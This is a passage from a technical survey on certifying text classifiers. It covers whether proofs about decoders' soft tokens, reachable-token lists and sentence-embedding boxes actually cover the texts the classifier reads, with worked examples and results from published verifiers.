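The term for k itself is zero, and the remaining weights sum to 1 − p. If Δ is the largest distance between any two embeddings in the vocabulary, no difference in the sum is longer than Δ, and therefore

‖x̃ − E(k)‖ ≤ (1 − p) Δ.

For the two-token decoder at z = 0.5 and T = 1, p is 0.731 and Δ is 2, so the bound is 0.538, which is exactly the distance from the soft token at 0.462 to the emitted token at 1. With more tokens, the bound is usually loose, because few of the other tokens are as far as Δ from the emitted one.

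To turn this into a statement about labels, one needs to know how fast the classifier's score can change. A classifier is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by a distance d changes the score by at most L × d. If the score at the soft token is at least m, the score at the hard token is at least m − L(1 − p)Δ. A certificate for the soft region therefore carries over to the emitted tokens when

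m > L (1 − p_min) Δ,

where p_min is the lowest probability that the top token has anywhere in Z. The two-token classifier has L = 1. At z = 0 both tokens have probability 0.5, so the required margin is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. The certificate's margin was 0.238, and no input to this classifier scores above 0.7, so no temperature could rescue the argument.

For a text of several positions, the total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances at each position. If the top token has probability 0.9 at each of 20 positions, the soft text is at most √20 × 0.1 × Δ, or about 0.45Δ, from the emitted text.

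This repair is sound because it enlarges the soft region until it contains the emitted tokens. But it requires the most enlargement where the decoder switches from one token to another. Suppose Z is in one piece, like a ball or a box, and the scores vary continuously over it.

If the decoder emits different tokens at the same position for different z in Z, then two tokens tie for the top score somewhere in Z, so p_min is at most 0.5 at every temperature.

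*Proof.* For each token, take the set of points in Z where no other token scores higher. There are finitely many such sets, they cover Z, and each includes its own boundary. A region in one piece can't split into several separate sets of this kind, so if two or more are non-empty, some pair must share a point. Two tokens have equal top scores there, hence equal probabilities, and neither can exceed 0.5. ∎

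The required margin is then at least LΔ/2. If instead each position has the same most likely token throughout Z, the top probabilities may all be close to 1 and the required margin tiny, but then there is only one sentence to check.

The case in between is more favourable. When the tied tokens are near-synonyms whose embeddings lie a short distance d apart, and the rest of the vocabulary has almost no probability, the soft token is only about d/2 from either of them. A classifier with a small L may well have a margin above L × d/2. To use this, the certificate must replace (1 − p)Δ with the sharper sum Σ pⱼ ‖E(j) − E(k)‖, and the margin must exceed L times that sum.

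### Why a low temperature does not settle it

For any fixed z other than 0, the soft token tanh(z/T) approaches the hard token as the temperature T falls to 0. At z = 0, the soft token is 0 at every temperature, midway between the two hard tokens. The decoder must still emit one of them, using some tie-breaking rule, so the distance between the soft and hard tokens stays at 1.

Near-ties behave almost as badly. If a token beats its only rival by 0.01 at temperature 0.1, its probability is

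1 / (1 + e^(−0.01/0.1)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.525.

In the example, the soft token is at 0.05, but the decoder emits b, whose embedding is at 1. For a token to have probability 0.99 against one rival, its logit must lead by about 4.6T, which is 0.46 at T = 0.1.

With a larger vocabulary, the top token needs a larger lead to reach the same probability. If all the other tokens trail it by the same amount γ, its probability among V tokens is 1 / (1 + (V − 1)e^(−γ/T)). With 32,000 tokens, a probability of 0.99 requires a lead of about 15T. At temperature 1, a token that leads every other token by 5 could still have a probability below half a percent, even though the decoder emits it.

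No temperature is safe for every region, either. The soft token depends only on the ratio z/T, so the region from −0.05 to 0.05 at T = 0.1 and the region from −0.005 to 0.005 at T = 0.01 both give the same soft interval of ±0.462 and the same false certificate with margin 0.238. The decoder emits both tokens in each region. Lowering the temperature can therefore remove a false certificate for a given Z, but a small enough Z around the same tie brings it back.

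*In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) relies on ties having probability zero when the scores include Gumbel noise, so for almost every draw the relaxation recovers the hard choice as the temperature goes to zero. This is enough for a statement about sampling, but a verifier has to cover every point of Z, including the ties. At any temperature above zero, points near a tie produce soft tokens that are far from every hard token.

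### Soft tokens inside the decoder, and what training can fix

The error bound compares a soft and a hard token computed from the same scores, as happens at the last step of a one-pass decoder. In Hu and colleagues' design, the decoder also reads its own soft tokens, so it computes the scores at later positions from a prefix that no real text has.

The two-token example can be extended with a second position, where the decoder writes "film" if the previous embedding is more than 0.7 from zero and "meal" otherwise. After a hard token, the embedding is ±1, so the decoder writes "film". In the soft run at T = 1, the embedding is never more than 0.462 from zero, so "meal" always has the top score. Hardening the second position at the end of the soft run therefore gives "meal", which the decoder never emits. A bound for such a decoder would have to track the error through every step.

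Logeswaran, Lee and Bengio (2018), in *Content preserving text generation with attribute controls*, object to training on soft sequences and generating hard ones because they say the mismatch introduces artefacts and gets worse with large vocabularies. They trained their own rewriting system on hard samples. On restaurant reviews, its sentences had a perplexity of 133, against 156 for the system of Hu and colleagues and 180 for another soft-trained system. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so lower is better. Human judges also rated its sentences more fluent, at 3.19 out of 5 against 2.51 and 2.54. The three systems differ in more than their sampling, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from hard tokens.

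Maddison and colleagues describe how a relaxed network can come to depend on the soft values. At high temperatures, its units can pass precise numbers between −1 and 1, which hold far more information than a binary choice, and performance drops when the numbers become discrete. They prove that a Concrete distribution over n options has no peak in the interior if its temperature is at most 1/(n − 1), which is about 0.00003 for 32,000 tokens. They call this limit a conservative guideline, and much higher temperatures worked better in their experiments with up to eight options.

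Training can shrink the mismatch. In a differentiable logic gate network, each unit learns a soft mixture of logic gates during training and is reduced to a single gate afterwards. *Mind the Gap* (2025) trains these networks with Gumbel noise and a straight-through estimator, so that the forward pass already uses single gates, and finds that the gap between training and final behaviour stays small. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) points out that the gap can have either sign, so discretising a network sometimes improves its performance.

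These gaps are averages over data. A single bad token makes the two-token certificate false, and this can happen even when the average difference between soft and hard accuracy is small. The same issue arises in simulating chemical reactions. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) warns that a relaxed state matches no possible state of the real process, because molecules come in whole numbers, and that parameters fitted to relaxed runs may fail in exact ones.

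The straight-through variant avoids soft inputs because its forward pass emits hard tokens, but its derivatives are those of a different function. In the example at T = 1, the derivative used in training is never above 1. A verifier that multiplied this bound by the width of Z would conclude that the token's embedding changes by at most 1 between z = −0.5 and z = 0.5, but it actually jumps by 2. The derivatives are still useful for finding a latent vector that produces a misclassified text, since one can decode that vector and check the result.

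### Three different claims about Gumbel noise

With Gumbel noise, the soft token depends on the noise as well as on z, so a certificate has to state which noise it covers. In the two-token example, the soft token depends on the noise only through the difference n = g_b − g_a, and at T = 1 it equals tanh(z + n/2).

A proof for one draw treats n as a constant. The verifier returns a certificate whenever |n| is below about 0.73. Maddison and colleagues show that n follows the logistic distribution, so this happens in about 35% of draws. Each certificate holds only for the soft tokens in its own draw, and not for the emitted tokens, which score −0.3 whatever the noise.

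Fixing the noise is legitimate if the decoder fixes it too, for example with a recorded seed, but the soft relaxation remains a problem.

A proof for bounded noise treats the noise as extra inputs with limits. If n stays between −0.7 and 0.7, which happens in about 34% of draws, the soft tokens lie within ±tanh(0.85), or ±0.691, and the verifier certifies them with a margin of 0.009. Covering nearly all noise for a realistic vocabulary requires very wide limits. With 32,000 tokens, all the noise values at a single position lie between about −2.8 and 15.7 with 99% probability. Within those limits, noise can lift any token above another whose score is up to 18 higher.

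If a proof covers noise of any size, its guarantee does extend to the emitted tokens. Whatever the scores are, some noise produces any desired set of positive probabilities, so the soft tokens fill the inside of the convex hull of the entire vocabulary's embeddings. If a continuous classifier scores at least m > 0 on all of these soft tokens, it also scores at least m at the corners of the hull, which are the hard tokens. But such a proof requires every text of that length to get the same label, so the verifier would correctly refuse to certify the classifier in the example, and it would refuse any useful classifier.

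A guarantee that holds with high probability over the noise is weaker than a proof that covers all noise. Randomised smoothing differs from both because it certifies the classifier's majority vote over noisy inputs. *Text-CRS* (2023) applies it to random word orders and perturbed embeddings, and the underlying classifier can still be wrong on a particular draw.

### What published certificates cover

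A search of research preprints found no paper that certifies a text classifier on a decoder's soft tokens, though one may exist in a venue the search did not cover. The papers on soft tokens discussed here use them for training, and the closest certificates guarantee other things.

Mirman and colleagues certify an image classifier that reads the decoder's pixels directly, so the vectors in their proof are the images the decoder produces. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) also certifies an image classifier, over a neighbourhood of latent codes, arguing that this captures a wider range of meaningful variation than changes to pixels. Neither result covers the case where the decoder's output goes through a discrete choice before it reaches the classifier.

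For text, *S-GBT* defines its target over real sentences with synonym swaps, without a decoder. Du and colleagues place a decoder before the classifier, so the classifier reads the decoder's output text, but only for the vectors they sampled.

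## Covering every token the decoder can emit

Soft tokens are a poor substitute for text because the region they form can miss the embeddings that the classifier receives. The fix is to determine which tokens the decoder could emit at each position and build the region from their embeddings. The problem then becomes one of word substitution, with the substitution lists derived from a proof about the decoder instead of a thesaurus.

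The procedure applies to a one-pass decoder that has a fixed number of positions and always emits the top-scoring token at each one. The classifier must also read exactly those tokens. If it splits the decoded text into different word pieces, the lists describe the wrong input.

### From score limits to token lists

Let oᵢₖ(z) be the decoder's score for token k at position i when the latent vector is z. The verifier then does three things:

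1. It propagates the latent region Z through the decoder with a sound method, such as IBP or linear bounds. This gives limits ℓᵢₖ ≤ oᵢₖ(z) ≤ uᵢₖ that hold for every z in Z.
2. At each position it finds the highest lower limit, Lᵢ = max ℓᵢₖ over all tokens k, and keeps every token with uᵢₖ ≥ Lᵢ. The kept tokens form the set Kᵢ.
3. It treats K₁, …, Kₙ as substitution lists. Either it runs the classifier on every combination of kept tokens, or it proves that the label is constant on the product of their convex hulls.

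Suppose the decoder has three tokens to choose from at some position:

| Token | Lower limit | Upper limit | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2.0 | 3.1 | Yes |
| fine | 1.4 | 2.6 | Yes |
| bad | −0.5 | 1.2 | No |

"Good" has the highest lower limit, 2.0. The score of "fine" can reach 2.6, so the limits don't rule out a latent vector for which "fine" scores highest. The score of "bad" never exceeds 1.2, which is below 2.0, so the decoder can't emit "bad" here.

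With "good" at (1, 0) and "fine" at (0, 1), the hull is the line segment between them. A classifier that computes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 gives 0.5 everywhere on that segment, so the verifier can issue a certificate. If looser score limits had raised the upper limit for "bad" to 2.0 or more, the list would have included "bad" too, and the verifier would probably not have issued a certificate.

**Claim.** Every sequence in D(Z) has its i-th token in Kᵢ for each position i, so its embedding lies in the product of the hulls of K₁, …, Kₙ.

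*Proof.* Take any z in Z and let k be the token that the decoder emits at position i. No token scores higher, so for every token j, oᵢₖ(z) ≥ oᵢⱼ(z) ≥ ℓᵢⱼ. Hence uᵢₖ ≥ oᵢₖ(z) ≥ Lᵢ, and k is in Kᵢ. This holds at every position. Each token's embedding is a corner or another point of the hull of its set, so the embedding of the whole sequence lies in the product of the hulls. ∎

The product of hulls can therefore serve as R in the containment rule. The proof holds however the decoder breaks ties, because a token that ties for the top score also passes the test. Softmax at any temperature preserves the order of the scores, so the verifier can stop at the raw scores and avoid the errors that bounding a softmax would add.

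### Ruling out more tokens

Kᵢ contains the reachable token set, but it can be larger. In the example, suppose one number t between 0 and 1 determines both scores, so that "good" scores 2.0 + 1.1t and "fine" scores 1.4 + 1.2t. These formulas give exactly the limits in the table. But "good" leads by 0.6 − 0.1t, which is at least 0.5, so the decoder always emits "good".

The verifier can check whether one token always outscores another by bounding the difference between their scores, as it does for class scores. If the lower bound on oᵢⱼ − oᵢₖ is above zero for some token j, then j outscores k everywhere in Z, and the verifier can drop k. With 32,000 tokens there are about 512 million pairs at each position, far too many to bound. Applying the interval test first and comparing only the surviving tokens takes less computation, since five survivors, for example, form only ten pairs.

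Even exact differences can leave an unreachable token on the list. Let z run from −1 to 1, and let three tokens score z, −z and −0.1. One of the first two always scores at least 0, so the decoder never emits the third. But neither scores higher than the third everywhere, so no single comparison removes it. Splitting Z at zero removes it, because the token scoring z leads the third by at least 0.1 on the right half, and the token scoring −z does on the left half.

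Splitting Z is sound if every piece gets the same label, because D(Z) is the union of what the decoder emits from the pieces. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses the same idea for images. It divides the possible states of a system into boxes and computes the set of actions the controller could output in each box. The number of pieces grows quickly with the dimension, though. Halving all 128 coordinates of one CALM chunk would give about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pieces. The one-pass decoder in *When Latent Geometry Is Not Enough* (2026) takes 768 latent numbers per token, so a 20-token text has 15,360 coordinates. In practice, a verifier can split along only a few directions, ideally those in which the decoder changes tokens.

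The number of tokens that can't be ruled out also depends on the bounding method. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) bounded a small image decoder for handwritten digits, with about 10,000 activations, over a box of latent vectors. The box extended α encoder standard deviations in each coordinate, and the proof had to show that the decoded image stayed close to the original. The semidefinite method proved this for α roughly 50 times as large as IBP could. For a text decoder, a difference that large could shorten the list of possible tokens from thousands to two.

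### Enumerating the sequences or using the hull

Only positions with more than one kept token increase the number of possible sequences. If a 200-token text has two kept tokens at ten positions and one at every other position, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. Classifying them all takes about a second at 1,000 texts per second. The check is exact for that set, and it works for any classifier, including a large transformer that no bounding method can handle.

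Keeping five tokens at each of 20 positions gives 5²⁰ sequences, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, which the same classifier would need roughly 3,000 years to check. The product of hulls contains all of these sequences and is defined by 100 embeddings, so a bounding method can cover them at once, though it may raise a false alarm.

A verifier can also enumerate the tokens at a few positions and use hulls at the rest. Enumerating three of the 20 positions takes 125 hull proofs, each for a smaller region than the full product. It makes sense to enumerate the positions where the hull loosens the classifier's bounds the most.

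### Combinations that no latent vector produces

Even with exact score limits, the procedure can raise false alarms because it treats the positions as independent, although they all depend on the same latent vector.

Suppose z runs from −1 to 1. At the first position, the decoder emits "not" when z is below −0.2 and "delightfully" when it is above. At the second, it emits "silly" below 0.2 and "clever" above. As z increases, the output changes from "not silly" to "delightfully silly" to "delightfully clever", and a film-review classifier may well label all three positive. Two tokens remain possible at each position, so the verifier also has to cover "not clever", which the decoder never emits because z can't be both below −0.2 and above 0.2. If the classifier labels "not clever" negative, certification fails with both enumeration and the hull.

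Splitting Z at zero solves this case. The second position can only be "silly" when z is below zero, and the first can only be "delightfully" when z is above zero, so neither half produces "not clever".

Some mixtures are real outputs, though, such as "delightfully silly", which mixes the texts at the two ends of Z. If Z is in one piece, we can move gradually from a point where the decoder emits "many thanks" to one where it emits "thank you". Unless both positions switch tokens at exactly the same point, the decoder emits "many you" or "thank thanks" along the way. The certificate has to cover that stretch even if it is very short.

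A decoder that samples each position separately can emit every sequence in the product of the per-position token lists, even from a single latent vector. *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation* (2026) proves that such decoders can represent only a small subset of the possible distributions over sequences.

### Points between tokens

The hull causes another kind of false alarm because it contains averages of tokens that are not tokens themselves. For example, if the kept tokens are at −1 and +1 and the classifier is |v| − 0.5, as before, enumeration gives a certificate after running the classifier twice. But the hull also contains the point 0, where the score is −0.5, so no sound method can certify the whole hull.

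When a list is too long to enumerate, the verifier can divide it into groups of similar tokens and take one hull per group. With tokens at −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, the hulls of the two pairs contain no point with a score below 0.4, but a single hull around all four fails. The number of group combinations multiplies across positions, as it does for tokens, so two groups at each of ten positions require 1,024 hull proofs.

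Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, show how much vectors that match no token can matter. They searched for inputs that make a German–English translation model write very long translations. When the search could move the embeddings at the chosen positions to any vector, it always found inputs that produced more than 500 tokens. They identify the restriction to real tokens as the bottleneck that kept the ordinary attack from succeeding consistently. A hull would contain far fewer vectors that match no token than their search could use, so the result overstates the problem for certificates.

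### Other rules for choosing a token

Diffusion models on embeddings end by rounding a vector h to the nearest token embedding. Halving and rearranging the linear comparison given earlier for this step shows that the nearest embedding e is the one with the highest value of

e·h − ‖e‖²/2.

This is an affine function of h, with weights e and constant term −‖e‖²/2. Rounding therefore applies one more affine layer and picks the token with the highest score, so the same test applies. For example, let h lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and let the token embeddings be −1, 0.2 and 1. Their scores lie in [−1.4, −0.6], [0, 0.16] and [−0.4, 0.4]. The highest lower limit is 0, so the verifier drops the token at −1, whose score is always below 0, and keeps the other two. Both are reachable, since rounding switches between them at h = 0.6.

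*Flexible Language Modeling in Continuous Space with Transformer-based Autoregressive Flows* (2025) describes a decoder with one Gaussian distribution per token. The better a token's Gaussian fits the latent vector, the more probable the token. If all the Gaussians have the same variance, the most probable token is the one whose mean is nearest the latent vector. If the variances differ, the scores are no longer affine. But if each Gaussian has independent coordinates, its log density is a sum of one parabola per coordinate, so a verifier can find its exact maximum and minimum on a box one coordinate at a time.

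Some decoders sample from the k highest-scoring tokens instead of always taking the first. The test then compares each token's upper limit with the k-th highest lower limit. If a token's upper limit is below that threshold, at least k other tokens score higher everywhere in Z, so the token is never among the top k. With k = 2, the threshold in the table drops from 2.0 to 1.4, and "bad" is still excluded. But every list has at least k tokens, even when Z is a single point, so with k = 5, a 20-token text has at least 5²⁰ possible versions.

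### A published proof for text recognition

The closest published proof about token choices is for networks that read text in photographs, such as street signs. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) proves that such a network returns the same text when every pixel may change by up to ε. It uses linear bounds like those described earlier and tests three network designs, with 42 possible symbols per position and 11 to 21 positions, called frames.

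One design outputs a sequence of symbols, one per frame, which a fixed rule collapses by merging repeats and deleting blanks. To certify it, the algorithm starts a list for each frame with the symbol predicted for the original image. It then tries to prove that this symbol outscores each of the other 41 for every permitted image, and adds any symbol for which the proof fails. Finally, it collapses every combination of listed symbols and issues a certificate if they all give the original text. The lists are kept sets in the sense above, computed from score differences with the predicted symbol as the only reference. A result of "unsafe" means that the proof failed, but the text may still never change, because the bounds are loose.

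The algorithm stops early if any list has more than three symbols. A frame and its two neighbours have at most three different predicted symbols, so a list of four must contain one that differs from all of them, and inserting it changes the text. The paper doesn't discuss the case in which that fourth symbol is the blank, which can sometimes be inserted without changing the text. The conclusion still holds in that case, because the three neighbouring symbols are all different letters and the list also contains the left neighbour's letter. Inserting that letter would merge it with the left neighbour and delete the middle letter.

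For 21 frames, this cap limits the final check to 3²¹ combinations, about 10 billion. The search was much smaller in practice. This design contains an LSTM whose bounds loosen at every step, so the lists usually grow from frame to frame, and the algorithm either stops early or checks only a couple of dozen combinations.

The table gives the share of correctly read images that the method certified, averaged here over six data sets with 200 images each:

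| Design | Parameters | ε = 0.001 (%) | ε = 0.003 (%) | ε = 0.005 (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, then collapse rule | about 500,000 | 96.8 | 72.7 | 39.5 | 49 |
| LSTMs, reading its own previous symbol | about 500,000 | 90.7 | 59.8 | 29.3 | 92 |
| Transformer, all positions in one pass | about 700,000 | 96.9 | 71.2 | 55.4 | 14 |

The one-pass transformer was the fastest to certify and had the highest certified share at the largest ε. The certified share of the two designs with LSTMs fell sharply on texts longer than nine characters. The transformer's share fell less because a longer text doesn't make the network deeper. This supports using one-pass decoders for text generation too, although the transformer had only five layers. Adding a sixth reduced its average certified share at ε = 0.005 from 55.4% to 43.3%.

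The proof covers one fixed text, so a classifier placed after the recogniser would need only a single run. To allow several texts, one would keep the lists but change the last step to collapse each combination and run the classifier on the result. The cap of three symbols would have to be removed, because a different text can have the same label. Without the cap, 21 frames with 42 symbols allow up to about 10³⁴ combinations.

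### A published proof about output length

Wang, Huang and colleagues prove a different property, that a decoder's output ends within a given number of steps. Their decoder generates one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the next step, which is the hard case for a verifier. They verify it with mixed-integer programming, which solves linear constraints where some unknowns must be whole numbers.

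For each token y at each step, they introduce a variable δᵧ that is 1 if the decoder emits y and 0 otherwise. With m for the highest score, u for the largest upper limit of any token and ℓᵧ for y's own lower limit, the constraints are

m ≥ oᵧ and m ≤ oᵧ + (u − ℓᵧ)(1 − δᵧ) for every token y, and Σ δᵧ = 1.

If δᵧ is 1, the second constraint forces oᵧ up to m, so y must have the top score. If δᵧ is 0, the constraint allows any scores within their limits. The next input to the decoder is Σ δᵧ E(y), which is the embedding of the emitted token because exactly one δᵧ equals 1. If the δᵧ could be fractions, the sum could be any point in the convex hull of the token embeddings. Requiring whole numbers excludes the points between tokens.

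A token that fails the interval test can never have δᵧ = 1, so a verifier could delete its variable in advance, which would matter for large vocabularies. The translation model that Wang, Huang and colleagues attacked has an input vocabulary of 36,548 tokens. With an output vocabulary of similar size, 75 steps would need about 2.7 million whole-number variables.

To prove a length limit, the solver unrolls the decoder for that many steps and searches for an input where, at every step, some other token outscores the end-of-text token. If no such input exists, the decoder must stop within the limit.

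The proof was run only on a small model that reads one to three handwritten digits from an image. The model has a four-layer image encoder and a recurrent decoder with 32 hidden units, and it reads 91.2% of test images correctly. For each image, the solver had 30 minutes to prove that no pixel change up to a given size could make the output longer than the true number of digits. It proved this for small changes, but for larger ones it often ran out of time, which left a large share of images undecided. A gradient attack did find longer outputs with these larger changes. For example, it altered an image of "6 1" so that the model read it as "6 1 1".

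Some real models violate this property. Random word changes lengthened one of the translation model's outputs from 6 tokens to 312. For Show-and-Tell, an image-captioning model, the attack on 500 images found only one caption longer than 20 words. This search doesn't prove there are no others, because the solver was never run on either of these larger models.

### One branch for each choice

Mixed-integer programming searches all choices together, but a verifier can also follow each possible choice separately. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) does this for a drone collision-avoidance system. Once per second, a network scores five commands, such as a weak left turn, and the system carries out the one with the lowest score. The previous command determines which of five networks runs next, so each choice affects later ones, as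 in a decoder that reads its own output.

For a box of aircraft positions, the verifier bounds the five scores and lists every command that could have the lowest one. It then starts a branch for each command, recording the command and the box of states it applies to. This pairing keeps part of the link between a command and the state that led to it, which is lost with separate lists for each position. Soundness follows by induction. If the real system is in one of the branches at one step, its next command is on that branch's list, so the system is in one of the new branches at the next step.

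Choosing one of five commands each second for 20 seconds could give 5²⁰ sequences, the same number as in the example of 20 positions. The verifier follows only the sequences that the score limits allow, and it ends a branch when the other aircraft leaves sensor range. For a text decoder, a branch would be the beginning of a text together with its part of Z, and it would end at the end-of-text token. The aircraft networks have six hidden layers of 50 units each and choose among five commands, while a text decoder has thousands of possible tokens at every step.

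Branching adds no work when only one token survives the interval test. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) looks for prompts with this property. The transformer reads a fixed string followed by a free string, and the paper bounds the largest change W that the free string can cause in any token's score. If the top token leads the runner-up by more than 2W for one free string, it stays on top for all of them. This matches the interval test, because the top token's score can fall by at most W and any other score can rise by at most W, so every rival's upper limit stays below the top token's lower limit.

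Their experiments used a single-layer transformer and free strings that were reorderings of one sentence. In some cases the proof still held as the model added its own tokens to the fixed string. In others, such as fixed strings from news texts, it stopped holding after a few tokens. For deeper models, they consider the bounds too loose to be useful.

### Sampling, length and feedback

If the decoder samples from the full softmax, the list of possible tokens at every position is the whole vocabulary. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) fixes the sampling noise to determine what a model would have written after a different prompt. When the noise is fixed, the verifier can add its values to the score limits. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats generation as a random process over a bounded set of tokens and checks statements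 about probabilities, which is a weaker guarantee than proving that every output gets the same label. If the text can vary in length, it may end wherever the end-of-text token is on the list, and the classifier needs a separate proof for each possible length. A decoder with no fixed maximum length also needs a proof that it stops. If the decoder reads its own output, the score limits at each position hold only for the tokens assumed before it, because changing one token changes the distribution of all later ones, as *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) points out.

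### From latent region to text classifier

No published work appears to extend a proof from a latent region through the decoder's token choices to a certified text classifier. Two lines of work cover the same path without a proof. Du and colleagues run a sampling test that decodes noisy latent vectors and queries the classifier. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) uses the classifier's output probabilities to learn a shift in the latent distribution of a transformer-based sentence VAE, then decodes candidates that might fool the classifier. Any decoded text that does fool the classifier is a real counterexample, so the method is a useful test before attempting a proof.

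The existing proofs of complete chains are for images. In the 2021 work on image-based controllers, the verifier joins an image generator to a controller, and the discrete choice comes after both networks. In a text chain, the discrete choice comes between the decoder and the classifier, so the classifier's proof has to start from the lists of possible tokens that the decoder's proof leaves. If loose bounds leave hundreds of tokens at each position, the hulls will cover much of the vocabulary and the classifier's proof will fail, even if the classifier is robust. A first experiment would therefore need a decoder small enough to bound tightly. CALM's chunk decoder, which has no attention, is a candidate if the region starts at the chunk vectors.

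## Regions drawn around sentence embeddings and hidden states

Drawing a box around the embeddings of whole sentences requires neither a decoder nor substitution lists. A fixed encoder embeds sample sentences that should share a label, and the verifier checks only the small network that maps embeddings to labels.

The proof leaves out the encoder because it is too large to verify. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) notes that BERT has roughly 110 million parameters, while verifiers could handle a few hundred thousand nodes. A later, longer study by Casadio and colleagues puts the limit at tens of millions of parameters, still fewer than BERT has.

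Leaving out the encoder creates the embedding gap. The box contains vectors that correspond to no sentence, and it may also contain the embedding of a sentence with a different meaning.

### One box per sentence

Casadio and colleagues work with two tasks in which failing to recognize a question could do harm. The R-U-A-Robot data set contains 6,800 questions to a chatbot. Half count as asking whether the user is talking to a machine, including 680 ambiguous ones that the researchers add to be safe. The other data set has 2,917 questions, of which 1,417 are medical questions that a chatbot perhaps should not answer.

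For each question that the classifier must catch, a program writes variants by inserting, deleting, replacing, swapping or repeating letters ("Are yovu a robot?"). It also deletes, repeats or reorders words and changes verbs ("Can u tell me if you are chatbot a?"). Two language models, Polyjuice and Vicuna, reword whole sentences. The encoder, a small version of Sentence-BERT, maps each variant to a vector, which the researchers reduce to 30 numbers. The classifier has one layer of 128 units and two outputs.

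The box around a question encloses the vectors of the question and its variants, like the box around a substitution list. To make the question's box tighter, Casadio and colleagues first use singular value decomposition to rotate the vectors so that the directions in which they vary most line up with the axes.

Suppose three variants have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the classifier's score is x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. All three score 0.5. The ordinary box is a square that includes (0, 2), where the score is −1.5, so the proof fails. Rotating by 45 degrees puts the three points along one axis, so the box shrinks to the line segment through them, where every point scores 0.5.

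A convex hull would be tighter still, but Casadio and colleagues rule it out because the computation needed to construct one grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The corner-by-corner calculation for word lists avoids that growth, but the verifiers they use take boxes as input.

### How many boxes pass, and how many sentences they hold

Casadio and colleagues report the share of boxes that a verifier proves, and the share of a separate set of machine-altered questions whose vectors fall inside at least one box. For comparison, they also draw a cube around each question's vector, extending a fixed distance ε in every coordinate, without using any variants. They use two verifiers: ERAN, which propagates linear bounds and can raise false alarms, and Marabou, which is complete and raises none given enough time.

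| Task | Region around each question | Proved by ERAN (%) | Proved by Marabou (%) | Altered questions inside a region (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67 | not reported | 1.95 |
| Chatbot | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 38.47 |
| Chatbot | Box around word-level variants | 1.80 | 11.69 | 47.67 |
| Medical | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 97.86 | not reported | 0.09 |
| Medical | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 5.00 | 37.96 | 28.49 |
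| Medical | Box around Polyjuice rewordings | 50.09 | 61.57 | 28.74 |

Nearly all of the smallest cubes can be certified, but on the medical task they contain only 10 of 11,209 altered questions. A certificate for such a cube covers little more than the question at its centre, and a single run of the classifier could check that question. Casadio and colleagues conceded in 2023 that proofs about such small regions give no more assurance than measuring accuracy. A single large box around all the chatbot questions, trimmed to exclude known questions of the other class, contains 50.91% of the altered ones, but ERAN cannot certify it.

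The shape of a region matters as well as its size. On the chatbot task, boxes drawn around variants and cubes with ε = 0.05 have nearly the same average volume, but Marabou verifies over six times as many boxes, and the boxes contain more of the altered questions.

The last column overstates what the certificates cover. Casadio and colleagues describe the 47.67% as sentences inside verified regions, but the figure is the same whichever classifier they verify, so it must count every box, proved or not. The altered questions are also automatic edits of the questions the boxes surround, so they don't show how often a user's own wording would land in a box.

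### What training and the choice of verifier add

Adding the variants to the training data did not reliably make boxes easier to prove. On the medical task, it lowered the share of Polyjuice boxes that Marabou proved from 61.57% to 38.22%. Adversarial training inside the boxes worked much better. Each training step searches the box for the point that the classifier gets most wrong, using a step size that fits the box's width in each coordinate, and then trains the classifier on that point. This raised the share of Polyjuice boxes proved to 82.24% on the medical task, and the share of word-level boxes proved from 11.69% to 45.12% on the chatbot task. Test accuracy fell by only about one percentage point on each task.

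If the altered chatbot questions were spread evenly over the proved and unproved boxes, about 21.5% of them (45.12% of 47.67%) would lie in a proved box.

To compare verifiers, Casadio and colleagues gave several of them the same medical classifier, trained adversarially, and the same Polyjuice boxes:

| Verifier | Region | Proved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Rotated boxes | 88.41 |
| Marabou | Rotated boxes | 82.24 |
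| ERAN | Rotated boxes | 57.36 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.73 |
| CORA | Rotated boxes | 29.10 |

At least 31% of the boxes are therefore false alarms for ERAN, since α,β-CROWN proves that the label is constant on them. Marabou also proves fewer boxes than α,β-CROWN. Because Marabou is a complete verifier, it presumably ran out of time on some of them. Zonotopes, regions formed by adding line segments in several directions, fit the sentences more closely than boxes and nearly doubled the share that CORA proves, but the complete verifiers do not accept zonotopes in practice.

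### Do the boxes hold the right sentences?

A proof about a box is useful only if the sentences inside the box belong to the class. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a user mentions liking to chat to a human and asks "are you one?", which Vicuna rewords as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rewording no longer asks whether the chatbot is human, but a box drawn around both sentences requires the classifier to treat the rewording as a request for disclosure.

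Two annotators judged 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. The label no longer fitted 20% of Vicuna's rewordings of the chatbot questions according to one annotator, and 24% according to the other. They often disagreed about which ones, partly because it is unclear which questions require a chatbot to identify itself. Rewordings of medical questions kept their labels more often but could be odd, as when Vicuna turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!"

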